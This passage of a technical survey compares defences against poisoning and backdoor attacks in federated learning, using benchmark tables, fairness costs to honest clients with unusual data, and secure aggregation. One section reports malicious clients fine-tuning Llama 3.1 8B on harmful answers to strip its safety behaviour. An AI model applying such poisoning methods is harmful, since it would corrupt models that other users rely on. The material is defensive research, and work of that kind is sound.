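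It also needs the clients' cooperation. A malicious client could skip the filtering or send the server a false average, and the server couldn't check because it has no access to the examples. *ProtegoFed* assumes that all clients are honest and proposes adding a filter such as FreqFed to handle dishonest ones.

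## How the filters compare under the same attacks

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own filters and chose the attacks and rival methods themselves. Zhang and colleagues instead ran 17 defences against the same 15 attacks in their FLPoison benchmark. Eight of the attacks are untargeted. The other seven aim at particular inputs, six by planting backdoors and one by mislabelling training examples.

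The benchmark uses MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, each with IID data and with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. It also uses two training algorithms, one in which clients send a single gradient per round and one in which they train for longer before sending an update. The second amounts to federated averaging with equal weights. Together these choices make 2,040 settings.

The table shows the main filters' results, averaged over attacks, data splits and algorithms. It also includes the plain mean, the coordinate-wise median and a fixed limit on update length for comparison. Dashes mark tests that failed because a defence's settings did not suit the task.

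| Defence | Accuracy on MNIST, untargeted attacks | Accuracy on CIFAR-10, untargeted attacks | Attack success on MNIST, targeted attacks | Attack success on CIFAR-10, targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Length limit | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
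| FoolsGold | 70.3% | – | 47.9% | – |
| Auror | 73.8% | 55.8% | 42.1% | 26.5% |
| SignGuard | 74.2% | 65.6% | 33.6% | 37.3% |
| DeepSight | 66.3% | 52.9% | 35.7% | – |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |

No defence performed best in every comparison. FLTrust was best against untargeted attacks, but on CIFAR-10 it stopped far fewer targeted attacks than Multi-Krum did. The length limit beat FLAME against untargeted attacks on MNIST but did almost nothing against targeted ones.

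FLTrust's server also holds clean examples from the same distribution as the clients' data, which the other filters lack. Zhang and colleagues credit FLTrust's results to this advantage. Cao and colleagues' own tests with unbalanced server data suggest that FLTrust would lose much of its lead without such data. Krum, Multi-Krum and Divide-and-Conquer instead need the expected number of attackers.

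The averages can also hide a serious weakness, because a real attacker would choose whichever attack works best. A defence that kept accuracy at 96% under six attacks and let it fall to 18% under the other two would average 76.5%, about the same as FLAME on MNIST. Some of the attacks hardly tested the defences. On CIFAR-10, the attack from *A Little Is Enough* left average accuracy at 70.1%, compared with 71.2% without an attack, because the formula that sets its strength produced too small a value.

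Uneven (non-IID) data made nearly all the defences worse. When clients sent single gradients on MNIST, FLAME's accuracy under untargeted attacks was 94.4% with IID data and 55.0% with non-IID data. The plain mean's accuracy also fell, from 71.2% to 47.0%, so FLAME's advantage shrank from 23 percentage points to 8. On CIFAR-10 with non-IID data and single gradients, FLAME was less than one point better than the mean. FLTrust's accuracy on MNIST fell only from 95.4% to 88.3%.

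Uneven data alone did little harm. On MNIST with single gradients and no attack, it lowered average accuracy across the defences from 96.9% to 93.7%. Under the Min-Max attack, which can push malicious updates further when honest updates are more spread out, it lowered average accuracy from 87% to 28%.

The number of attackers affected the defences differently. In another test on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues raised the share of malicious clients from 10% to 48%. Under untargeted attacks, accuracy fell by about 35% with Krum, 20% with FLAME and 1% with FLTrust and Divide-and-Conquer. Under backdoor attacks, FLTrust and Divide-and-Conquer deteriorated most, and FLAME gave the best protection.

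Running time varied even more than accuracy. On MNIST, DeepSight took 1.7 million times as long as plain averaging, partly because it runs thousands of random inputs through every model. Most defences based on simple statistics, including Krum and the median, took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging.

### Why a filter can do worse than the mean

Krum and Multi-Krum were less accurate than the plain mean under untargeted attacks on MNIST. Filtering can lower accuracy even when nobody attacks. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared filters using 1,000 clients trained on non-IID CIFAR-10 data without an attack. Accuracy was 86.6% with the plain mean and 46.9% with Krum. Multi-Krum and Divide-and-Conquer, which average many updates where Krum uses only one, lost less than one percentage point.

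An attack designed for a particular filter can do more damage under that filter than under a plain mean. The Fang attack in FLPoison searches for a harmful update that Krum will select. If it succeeds, that update becomes the whole training step. Under a plain mean, ten attackers among 50 clients would supply only a fifth of the step, unless they enlarged their updates.

Removing honest clients raises the attackers' share of the average, as it did in the tests of FLAME's clustering step and FLDetector. The unfiltered mean keeps all the honest updates, which may be enough to outweigh a small attack.

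### Test choices that flatter a defence

Khan and colleagues examined how 50 papers on defences had tested them.

| Choice | Share of the 50 papers |
|---|---|
| MNIST as the only data set | about 30% |
| IID data | about 50% |
| Single gradients instead of federated averaging | about 40% |
| Simple attacks, such as random noise or reversed updates | about 40% |
| Tests in a cross-device federation | 24% |
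| Results for individual clients | 4% |

A defence can look stronger on MNIST than it is, because the task is easy to learn even under attack. In one test with 20% malicious clients, a trimmed mean lost almost no accuracy on MNIST but up to 50% on CIFAR-10. Khan and colleagues therefore call MNIST intrinsically robust, but this does not hold for every attack. In FLPoison, untargeted attacks reduced accuracy by an average of 31 percentage points on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. Much of the damage on MNIST came from attacks on non-IID data.

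IID data make malicious updates easier to spot. Having clients send single gradients slows training and gives the attacker more rounds, so the attack looks worse and a remedy looks more valuable. In the original test of FedRecover, a method for repairing poisoned models, an attack reduced accuracy on MNIST from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds of single gradients. When Khan and colleagues used federated averaging instead, training took 50 rounds and the attack reduced accuracy only from 98% to 96%, which left little to repair.

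Simple attacks make filters that look for obvious outliers seem more effective than they are. On clothing images with very uneven data, a trimmed mean kept 59% accuracy under a fixed attack and 51% under one that adapted to the clients' updates in each round. FLDetector likewise missed far more attackers once they knew how it worked. Yet random noise and reversed updates were among the most damaging attacks on CIFAR-10 in FLPoison. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to defences that detect outliers without also using robust statistics to limit the effect of those they miss. A defence therefore needs to be tested against both simple and adaptive attacks.

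Comparing clients and keeping records on them is easier in a test with only 100 clients that all take part in every round. Such a test can therefore make a filter look more useful than it would be in a cross-device system.

Only two of the 50 papers reported results for individual clients, although a good average can hide clients for whom the model works badly. Overall accuracy can also hide damage to rare classes. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the examples from nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and attacked a model protected by a trimmed mean. Overall accuracy was 48%, higher than the 43% under the same attack with balanced data, but the large class raised that figure. The average of the ten classes' accuracies was only 27%.

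### How many attackers to expect

Many papers assume that a fifth or a quarter of the clients are malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that 25% of the roughly one billion installations of Google's Gboard would be 250 million phones. They consider much smaller shares realistic, especially for attackers who alter updates directly, who must control the training software on each device. The table shows the accuracy of plain averaging under untargeted attacks with these smaller shares.

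| Data | No attack | 0.1% of clients poison their data | 0.01% of clients alter their updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even the plain mean is highly robust in practice. That conclusion fits the poisoned-data results better than it fits the other results. A loss of nine or ten percentage points on two of the three tasks would matter to most operators, and 0.01% of Gboard's installations is still 100,000 phones.

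With 1% of clients malicious, attacks on robust aggregation rules reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings, and a simple limit on update length protected the model as well as more elaborate methods. Limiting how many examples each client can contribute was also effective against poisoned data. An operator of a very large federation may therefore gain little from using a complicated filter against untargeted poisoning.

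Khan and colleagues' results on a language task support the same conclusion. The clients were users of the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and the plain mean withstood an attack by fewer than 5% of them, though another passage in the paper puts the harmless share below 2%. The attack did significant damage when 20% of clients were malicious, which would require control of more than 60,000 devices. With 50 clients per round, an attacker share of 5% puts an average of 2.5 attackers in each round. At a share of 0.1%, about 95% of rounds contain no attackers.

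Both studies measured untargeted poisoning, so they do not show that backdoors are harmless at such shares. The argument about cost applies less well to a cross-silo federation, where an attacker needs to compromise only one or two members. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such an attack unlikely because the members sign contracts and maintain their software professionally. These safeguards make a break-in less likely but do not limit the damage if one occurs.

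### Later benchmarks

The ranking from FLPoison does not hold up well in later tests, and FLAME's position changes the most. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested backdoors on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them malicious. The server drew ten clients at random each round, and the attack began only after the model's main training. They left out FLTrust because it requires the server to have clean data, which they consider incompatible with the privacy federated learning is meant to provide.

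The table shows the results for a backdoor with a fixed trigger pattern. The two detection rates cover only rounds with at least one attacker.

| Filter | Removed updates that were malicious | Malicious updates removed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 58% |
| Multi-Krum | 83% | 83% | 12% |
| FLDetector | 40% | 20% | 52% |
| DeepSight | 7% | 10% | 68% |
| FLAME | 4% | 12% | 84% |

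FLAME made the backdoor more effective than it was without a defence. In rounds with an attacker, about 15% of the clients are malicious on average, so a filter that removed clients at random would score about 15% in the first column, but FLAME scored 4%. Its two detection rates imply that it removed about four of the ten clients per round, nearly all of them honest, which raised the attackers' share of the remaining updates to about 23%.

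Multi-Krum did much better, but Dao and colleagues gave it the exact number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not have. Part of its lead therefore comes from extra information, as did part of FLTrust's lead in FLPoison.

Two attacks that optimise the trigger pattern against the current model succeeded on 60% to 100% of the chosen inputs, whichever of the four filters was used. One reason is that such a trigger can make even an unpoisoned model misclassify inputs, as an adversarial example does. One of the triggers worked on up to 60% of the CIFAR-10 test images before any client had submitted a poisoned update. No filter can prevent that part of the attack, because it does not depend on the updates.

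The timing of an attack can also reverse the ranking. When attackers used the fixed trigger over many rounds, the backdoor succeeded on 5% of the chosen inputs with Krum and 49% with a length limit. When they attacked in a single round with greatly enlarged updates, it succeeded on 76% with Krum and 0% with the length limit. Dao and colleagues explain that the enlarged updates were far from the honest ones but close to one another, so they received good nearest-neighbour scores under Krum.

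Programming errors account for some differences between studies. Dao and colleagues found that most attack programs add the trigger after preparing the image for the network, whereas a real attacker would have to change the original image. Correcting an error in one attack made it much less effective. Another program miscalculated the distances between DeepSight's clusters, which made DeepSight look worse at finding attackers.

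FLAME also did well in a more recent benchmark, *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026), which mainly studies federations without a server but also compares defences in a federation with one. With a server, FLAME and Multi-Krum kept the attack success rate at roughly 16% to 21%, while it reached as much as 84% across a group of weaker defences that included DeepSight and a length limit. By default, every client takes part in each round and 15% are malicious. This steadier mix of clients may have helped FLAME, though the two benchmarks also differ in other ways. When there was no server and each client filtered its neighbours' models, defences designed for a central server failed with as few as 15% malicious clients.

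### Tests on a language model

*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested the same filters and found that they gave little protection. Ten clients fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 8B by training small LoRA matrices. Seven trained on ordinary chatbot conversations, and three trained on harmful answers to make the finished model comply with harmful requests in general, without a trigger.

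The table shows how often an automated judge rated the model's answers to harmful requests as safe. The columns are for two conversation datasets that the honest clients used.

| Defence | LMSYS-Chat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean, no attack | 76% | 54% |
| Plain mean | 15% | 8% |
| Multi-Krum | 21% | 4% |
| FoolsGold | 18% | 8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 17% | 6% |
| FLAME | 18% | 6% |
| Safe-FedLLM, best version on LMSYS-Chat | 77% | 51% |

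Tao and colleagues argue that older filters fail because they rely on honest updates clustering together, and honest LoRA updates do not. But their test was also unusually hard for any filter that needs an honest majority, because the server drew only three clients per round. Krum's guarantee does not cover even one attacker among three. With random draws, 71% of rounds contain at least one attacker and 18% contain a malicious majority. The filters might therefore have failed on an image task too.

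Safe-FedLLM judges each client's update with a trained classifier instead of comparing clients with one another. Before the federation starts, the server trains this classifier on labelled honest and malicious LoRA updates from a simulated federation. During federated training, the server uses the classifier's output to reduce the weight of suspicious clients. The method doesn't need an honest majority in each round, but the server has to know in advance what malicious updates look like. Clients also have to start from the same random LoRA values as in the classifier's training data, and the server may have to retrain the classifier for each new language model.

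## Honest clients with unusual data

A filter that uses only the updates cannot avoid some mistakes about honest clients. Suppose a server receives updates from A, B, C and D, the four similar honest clients in the seven-client round, and a fifth update, (0.2, 1.0). If the fifth update comes from E, the honest client with unusual data, the correct step is the mean of all five, (0.84, 0.24). If it comes from an attacker, the correct step is the mean of the other four, (1.0, 0.05). The server receives the same five vectors either way, so its rule has to treat the two cases alike. The two correct steps are 0.25 apart, so any step the server chooses is at least 0.12 from one of them.

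An attacker can send the same series of updates that an honest client with unusual data would, so records of past updates are not enough to tell the two apart. The server also needs information that the updates do not contain. It might have labelled examples of the unusual kind and test whether the update improves the model on them. It might know who the client is, for instance a hospital that treats a rare disease. Or it might ask other clients to test the update on their own data.

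### How much error is unavoidable

The size of the unavoidable error depends on how much honest clients differ. Suppose a model has one parameter, a share $\delta$ of the clients send $x$, and the rest send 0. The correct average is 0 if the clients that send $x$ are malicious and $\delta x$ if they are honest, so the server is wrong by at least $\delta x/2$ in one of the two cases. If they are honest, the variance among honest clients is $\zeta^2=\delta(1-\delta)x^2$. In terms of this variance,

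$$\text{squared error}\;\ge\;\frac{\delta^2x^2}{4}=\frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{4(1-\delta)} .$$

The error is at least 25% of $\zeta$ when the suspicious group makes up 20% of the clients, and at least 5% of $\zeta$ when it makes up 1%.

In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) prove a bound of the same form for training as a whole. For any training algorithm, there are honest clients whose data differ by at most $\zeta^2$ and for which the squared gradient at the finished model is at least of order $\delta\zeta^2$, when at the best model it would be zero. Longer training and more precise gradients cannot remove this error, because it comes from not knowing which clients are honest.

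Differences between clients also reduce the number of attackers that any method can withstand. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, assume that the variance of the honest gradients is at most $G^2+B^2\lVert g\rVert^2$, where $g$ is their mean. $G$ measures the disagreement that remains when the mean gradient is zero, and $B$ measures how fast disagreement grows with the gradient. If $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee a useful result unless

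$$\frac fn<\frac1{2+B^2} .$$

With $B=0$, this is the usual requirement of an honest majority. With $B=1$, attackers must make up less than a third of the clients, and with $B=2$, less than a sixth. Below the limit, the smallest error that an algorithm can guarantee is proportional to $G^2f/(n-(2+B^2)f)$. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, this error triples as $B^2$ rises from 0 to 2, and no guarantee is possible once $B^2$ reaches 3.

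The proof uses the same kind of ambiguity as the five-client example. One group of $f$ clients pulls the model strongly towards a point $z$, another group of $f$ pulls it equally hard towards zero, and the remaining clients pull it weakly towards zero. Either strong group could be the malicious one. When the remaining clients pull more weakly, $z$ can be further from zero without breaking the assumption about honest clients, and the error is larger if the server guesses wrong.

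These are worst-case results, and Karimireddy and colleagues describe a way to avoid them. If a model is large enough to fit every honest client's data, every honest gradient is zero at the best model, so $G$ is zero. Honest updates then increasingly agree as training proceeds, which makes attackers easier to spot. With few enough attackers, training can reach the best model exactly. But the model must first learn the unusual clients' data, and a filter that rejects those clients from the start may prevent that.

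An attacker can exploit the ambiguity with the mimic attack by Karimireddy and colleagues, in which every malicious client copies the same honest client. This gives that client's data too much influence. No filter can identify the copies as malicious from their content, because an honest client sent the same update. FoolsGold, which looks for updates that are too similar, would detect the copies but would also penalise the honest client.

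### The airline experiments

Wang and colleagues looked for this problem while studying edge-case backdoors, which target rare inputs. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 200 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The attacker was active once every ten rounds and labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Ten honest clients also held Southwest photographs, and the researchers counted how often Krum and Multi-Krum accepted each client's update.

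Krum never selected the attacker or any of the ten honest clients with unusual data. Multi-Krum occasionally accepted these honest clients, but only when several appeared in the same round, because their updates then had close neighbours. If the server draws clients at random, only about 8% of rounds contain two or more of the ten. Rare clients can therefore lack close neighbours in most rounds, even when the whole population contains enough similar clients to provide them.

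Adding noise to the global model, as FLAME does after filtering, has a similar drawback. In the same study, noise weakened the backdoor, but increasing it reduced accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes more than on the ordinary test images.

Wang and colleagues also measured how exclusion affects a single client. They divided CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images evenly and at random among 90 clients, about 556 each, and all the clients took part in every round. One honest client, Client 0, also received 588 photographs of WOW Airlines planes, correctly labelled as airplanes, which more than doubled its data. The attacker trained on a mix of ordinary images and mislabelled photographs of Southwest planes for 50 consecutive rounds.

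They measured fairness by the accuracy parity ratio, or AP ratio. If $p_i$ is the model's accuracy on client $i$'s data, the ratio is

$$\text{AP ratio}=\frac{\min_i p_i}{\max_i p_i} .$$

The ratio of the worst-served client's accuracy to the best-served client's accuracy is 1 if the model works equally well for every client. If those accuracies are 45% and 90%, the ratio is 0.5.

With Krum, the backdoor failed because Krum never selected the attacker's update. But Krum also rejected Client 0's updates, so the model classified the WOW planes poorly and the AP ratio was low. Without a defence, the model learned from Client 0 and the AP ratio improved, but the backdoor also worked.

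Giving the other clients IID data isolates the effect well, because Client 0 is then the only honest client with unusual data. Krum discards every update but one, so the test is a harsh measure of filters in general. This hardly affected the other honest clients, because the chosen update came from the same kinds of images as theirs. A filter that keeps most updates might have accepted Client 0's update, but it might also have accepted one from the attacker, whose data were unusual in much the same way.

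### Demographic minorities

A client's data can also be unusual because of who its users are. Singh, Blanco-Justicia and Domingo-Ferrer (2023) gave some clients only records of people from a minority group in *Fair detection of poisoning attacks in federated learning*. In their income-prediction task, 30 clients held records of people who were not Black, 19 held records of Black people, and one attacker labelled Black people with low incomes as high earners. The other tasks were predicting whether an athlete was tall and whether a bank customer would open a term deposit.

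A common type of filter, which rejects updates unusually far from the mean, flagged 183, 385 and 271 updates from honest minority clients over 100 rounds of the three tasks. The table gives these counts as rates, calculated as if every client took part in every round. It also includes three filters that group similar clients. One uses demographic attributes the clients declare, one fits a mixture of bell curves to the updates, and one, DBSCAN, rejects only updates outside every dense region.

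| Minority group | Distance from the mean | Declared attributes | Mixture of bell curves | DBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people (income) | 9.6% | 5.4% | 6.9% | 6.6% |
| Men from 19 Asian countries (height) | 13.3% | 7.3% | 7.8% | 8.1% |
| Divorced people (term deposits) | 14.3% | 8.3% | 9.1% | 8.6% |

Grouping reduced the wrongful rejections by 28% to 45%. It is less clear that the distance filter singled out minorities. Singh and colleagues report that, with this filter, the wrongful rejection rates of minority and majority clients differed by only 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points in eight of nine runs, so the filter must have wrongly rejected majority clients' updates at a similar rate. Minority clients made up about a third of each federation, so each had far more clients with similar data than Client 0 did.

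The study's results are harder to interpret because its minority clients must have held repeated records. Giving 19 clients 1,500 records of Black people each would take 28,500 records, but the data set has only 4,228. The other two minority groups are also several times too small. Repetition makes minority clients' updates more alike and easier to group than they would be in practice.

### Clients with skewed data

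Rodríguez-Barroso, Luzón and Herrera (2024), in *RAB²-DEF*, counted how often filters reject "poor clients", their term for honest clients with skewed data. They compared DDaBA, an earlier filter that ranks clients by accuracy on the server's images, with their own filter, RAB²-DEF. For each server image, RAB²-DEF estimates how much each part of the image influences a client model's answer, and it rejects clients whose estimates differ too much from the others'. The idea is that a model trained on few kinds of data may be inaccurate but still base its answers on the relevant parts of an image.

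On CIFAR-10 with a backdoor attack, DDaBA rejected an average of 1.72 poor clients per round, and RAB²-DEF rejected 0.31. There appear to have been five such clients, which would make the rates 34% and 6%. With mislabelled data instead of a backdoor, the averages were 1.03 and 0.15. RAB²-DEF also caught more backdoor attackers per round, 4.18 compared with 3.39 for DDaBA.

In the CIFAR-10 backdoor test, poor clients' accuracy was 85% with RAB²-DEF and 70% with DDaBA. This comparison overstates the harm from filtering because the study evaluated rejected clients on models they had trained alone, whereas in ordinary federated learning they would still receive the global model. The attacks were also simple, and none was designed to reproduce a normal map of influence.

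Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025) observe that when clients have different mixes of labels, filters often flag unusual updates from honest clients while letting attackers' crafted updates through. How much these false alarms matter depends on the number of attackers.

### False alarms when attackers are rare

Suppose one of 1,000 clients is malicious, and a filter catches it but also flags 5% of the honest clients. The filter then drops about 50 honest clients along with the attacker, so only about 2% of the clients it flags are malicious.

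In general, if a share $\beta$ of clients is malicious, the number of honest clients dropped for each attacker caught is

$$\frac{(1-\beta)\times\text{false positive rate}}{\beta\times(1-\text{false negative rate})} .$$

The table assumes that the filter catches every attacker. SURA, the unlearning test, had a false positive rate of about 1.7% in its main experiment, and FLAME's was about 32% in the tests of FedSurrogate.

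| False positive rate | 20% malicious | 1% malicious | 0.1% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 0.07 | 1.7 | 17 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 5 | 50 |
| 32% | 1.3 | 32 | 320 |

In most experiments, the share of malicious clients is close to that in the first column of results, but the shares that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for very large federations are closer to the last. A filter that looks precise in a paper can therefore produce mostly false alarms in use. If 0.1% of clients are malicious, a filter needs a false positive rate of at most about 0.1% to drop no more than one honest client per attacker.

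Wrongly rejecting 5% of honest updates does little harm if the filter rejects different clients each round, but much more if it always rejects the same ones. In a federation of 1,000 clients, a filter that rejects the same 50 honest clients every round has a false positive rate of about 5%. If those 50 all hold a rare kind of data, the model might never learn from it. FedMAST's wrongful rejections did fall heavily on the same few clients. Researchers could detect this pattern by reporting false positive rates for each client or group.

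### Mixing updates before scoring

Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, which makes unusual clients stand out less. The server randomly shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of $s$ clients and averages each bucket. It then applies a rule such as Krum or the median to the bucket averages. An average of several honest updates varies less than a single update, and the shuffle groups clients differently in each round.

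In the seven-client round, E's update is 1.24 from the mean of A, B, C and D. If E shares a bucket with A, their average is (0.6, 0.5), which is 0.60 from that mean. But if E shares a bucket with F, the crude attacker, their average is (−2.9, 0.5), and the server will probably discard E's contribution along with F's.

The table shows test accuracy on handwritten digits with buckets of two. In the test without attackers, some digits were much rarer than others and clients held different digits. In the mimic attack, five of 25 clients copied an honest client. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

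| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, with buckets | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, with buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |

Without bucketing, models trained with the robust rules learned only the most common digits, even though nobody attacked. Bucketing recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the plain mean did better in every comparison.

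Mixing also spreads the attackers' influence. With five attackers among 25 clients, a random pair includes at least one attacker 37% of the time. With buckets of three, the figure is about 50%, so honest buckets are no longer the majority. In the worst case, bucketing multiplies the malicious share by the bucket size $s$. The proof for Krum requires this larger share to stay below a quarter, so with buckets of two, fewer than one client in eight may be malicious. The server also can't tell which client caused a bad bucket average.

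### Reducing weights instead of excluding

A server can keep suspicious clients but give their updates less weight, as FedSurrogate does with a weight of 0.3. An honest client with rare data then still influences the model, though more slowly. An attacker does too, and can make up for the lower weight by sending an update 3.3 times as long or by attacking in about three times as many rounds. A limit on update length prevents the longer update but not the extra rounds.

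Some fair-training methods give more weight to clients for whom the model works badly. This helps honest clients with rare data, but a client with wrong labels also has a high loss, so it may gain weight too. *FairMean* (2026) tests a method designed for this problem on ten clients, two of which have mislabelled data. On clothing images and CIFAR-10, the method had the highest accuracy for the worst-served honest client under both types of mislabelling tested. However, the paper leaves to future work how to account for honest differences between clients while limiting the effect of poisoned labels.

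### Validation by group in FedVal

A server with labelled examples from each group can check whether an unusual update helps a group that the model serves badly. Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, score each client's model separately on every label. If $L_{k,d}$ is the loss of client $d$'s model on label $k$, $\bar L_k$ the clients' average loss on that label, $\bar L$ the average over all labels, and $M_k$ a measure of spread, the score is

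$$S_d=\sum_k\left[\max\!\left(1,\Big(\frac{\bar L_k}{\bar L}\Big)^{s_2}\right)\frac{s_1(\bar L_k-L_{k,d})}{M_k}+C s_1\right].$$

The fraction on the right rewards a client for doing better than average on a label. The factor in front of it increases the reward for labels on which the models generally do badly. The constant $Cs_1$ ensures that an average client keeps some weight. The server weights clients in proportion to their scores and adjusts $s_2$ each round to minimise the loss on its balanced set of examples.

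Suppose there are two labels, with average losses of 0.5 and 2.0, and $s_1=s_2=C=3$. An average client scores 18. A client whose loss is one unit of spread below average on the difficult label and one unit above average on the easy one scores about 27, so it gets 1.5 times the average client's weight, whereas a distance filter might well have rejected it.

Valadi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with two classes missing from 70% of the clients. Accuracy on those classes stayed near zero with plain averaging and Multi-Krum, but FedVal learned them. On handwritten characters, accuracy on lower-case letters, the rarest group, was 32% with plain averaging and 53% with FedVal. In an income-prediction task, a version of FedVal that also scored differences between demographic groups raised recall, the share of positive cases the model identifies, from 19% to 50% for an underrepresented group.

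Ten examples per class were enough to resist the attacks in the study, and training still succeeded when 80% of clients were malicious. But the backdoor in the study made the model label ordinary horses as deer, which the server can detect by testing the model on examples of horses. An attacker with an edge-case backdoor could earn extra weight by training well on a difficult label and still plant the backdoor on inputs that the server does not test. FedVal would also fail to recognise Client 0's contribution unless the server's examples included similar planes.

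The scores also depend on averages over the clients' models, which colluding attackers can distort. Valadi and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it mostly irrelevant for classification, because they take the loss to be limited. Cross-entropy, the most common classification loss, has no upper limit unless the server caps it.

Testing by group can also help reveal attacks on fairness. *Fairis* (2026) describes attacks that make the model less fair while keeping overall accuracy close to normal, so distance filters don't flag them. It therefore weights clients by a fairness score. *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (2025) points out that remedies for unfairness usually assume it comes from skewed data rather than an adversary.

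### A second vote

*Preventing harm to the rare in combating the malicious* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which clients vote on models the server has rejected. The server keeps the models closest to the others, as Multi-Krum does, and averages them. It then sends the rejected models to all clients, which test them on their own data. A client votes for a model if it is at least as accurate as the global model, and the server readmits any model that more than half of the clients support. Training continues while the clients vote, so a readmitted model may be a few rounds old. A neural network trained by trial and error sets its weight.

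Accuracy on handwritten digits was about 8% higher than with plain averaging and 7% higher than with FLAME. When attackers flipped labels, the vote excluded every malicious model and readmitted more than 90% of the honest models trained on unusual data.

The vote works if a model trained on unusual data also does well on other clients' data. A client that has only rare data may be voted down because most voters have no examples on which its model does better. A backdoored model can also pass the vote, since backdoors may not show up in accuracy, as Jiang and colleagues note.

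Malicious clients can vote too. If 40 of 100 clients are malicious, a poisoned model needs votes from only 11 of the 60 honest clients to win a majority, while an honest model that the attackers oppose needs 51. The procedure also gives attackers copies of honest clients' models, which reduces those clients' privacy and can help the attackers imitate unusual but honest updates.

### Separate groups, separate models

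The server can also compare clients only with others like them, so that an honest minority client doesn't have to resemble the majority. Singh and colleagues place clients in small groups by declared characteristics such as sex, age and ethnicity. Each group trains its own model and rejects outliers among its members, and the server then averages the groups' models.

Attackers can take over small groups more easily. Singh and colleagues say the minimum group size must be large enough to make collusion by a whole group unlikely, yet they got their best results with a minimum of three. Two attackers can form a majority in a group of three by declaring the right attributes. The server cannot easily check these declarations, and honest clients have to reveal sensitive information to make them.

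Finding groups from the updates avoids the declarations, but attackers can exploit this method too. With one of the settings tested, DBSCAN needs only five updates close together to form a dense region, so five attackers who send similar updates can pass as a minority. FoolsGold would flag them for their similarity, but it might also flag five honest clients from a real minority.

If the server keeps the groups' models separate permanently, an attacker can harm only the group it joins, but it harms that group more. A client supplies 2% of the average when all 50 clients are averaged together, but 20% in a group of five.

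## Filtering when secure aggregation hides the updates

Almost every filter described so far needs individual updates, which can reveal the data that federated learning is supposed to keep private. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work that reconstructed clients' training data from their gradients. Nguyen and colleagues cite other attacks that infer whether a client trained on a particular example, or what share of its data belongs to one class. The server can link anything it learns from an individual update to a particular client, which is much harder with an average of many updates. Secure aggregation therefore gives the server only the sum of the updates.

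### How the masks cancel

Clients round their updates to whole numbers before masking them. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, for every parameter. One client adds the masks to its update and the other subtracts them, so the masks cancel when the server adds up the updates. All sums wrap around at a fixed limit, as the hours do on a clock.

Suppose A, B and C from the seven-client round mask the first entries of their updates, which are 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1. They first multiply these by ten to get the whole numbers 10, 9 and 11. Sums wrap around at 100. A and B share the secret 37, A and C share 81, and B and C share 64.

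| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | +37, +81 | 28 |
| B | 9 | −37, +64 | 36 |
| C | 11 | −81, −64 | 66 |
| Sum | 30 | 0 | 130, which wraps to 30 |

The server learns that the sum is 30, but each number it receives could stand for any update, because the masks make every value from 0 to 99 equally likely.

If the crude attacker F takes C's place and submits −60, it sends 95 with the same masks. The sum wraps to 59, which represents −41 because the upper half of the range is used for negative numbers. The attack has its full effect, and the server can't detect it from the 95 that F sends.

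If a client disconnects after the others have masked their updates, its masks no longer cancel. To prepare for this, clients give one another shares of their secret keys in advance, and the remaining clients can reconstruct the missing masks if there are enough of them. Lycklama and colleagues warn that the standard protocol protects privacy but does not guarantee a correct sum. A malicious client can change the result arbitrarily by using inconsistent masks.

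The server can still use any defence that needs only the sum, such as adding noise to the global model. It may also notice an untargeted attack because accuracy stops improving, but it can't tell which client is responsible. It can no longer measure an individual update's length, distance or direction, test a client's model, or compare an update with earlier ones. Of the scores described so far, only FL-LTD's doesn't need the update, because it uses the loss each client reports. However, FL-LTD also reduces the weight of suspicious updates, which the server can't do by itself once they are masked. Bhaskar and colleagues leave combining FL-LTD with secure aggregation to future work.

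There are four main ways to recover some ability to filter.

| Approach | What the server learns besides the result | Whom the clients must trust | What it can filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score sums of small groups | each group's sum | the server, to follow the protocol | groups, by almost any score |
| Have clients prove a property of their update | whether each client passed | the server, to follow the protocol | updates that fail a fixed test |
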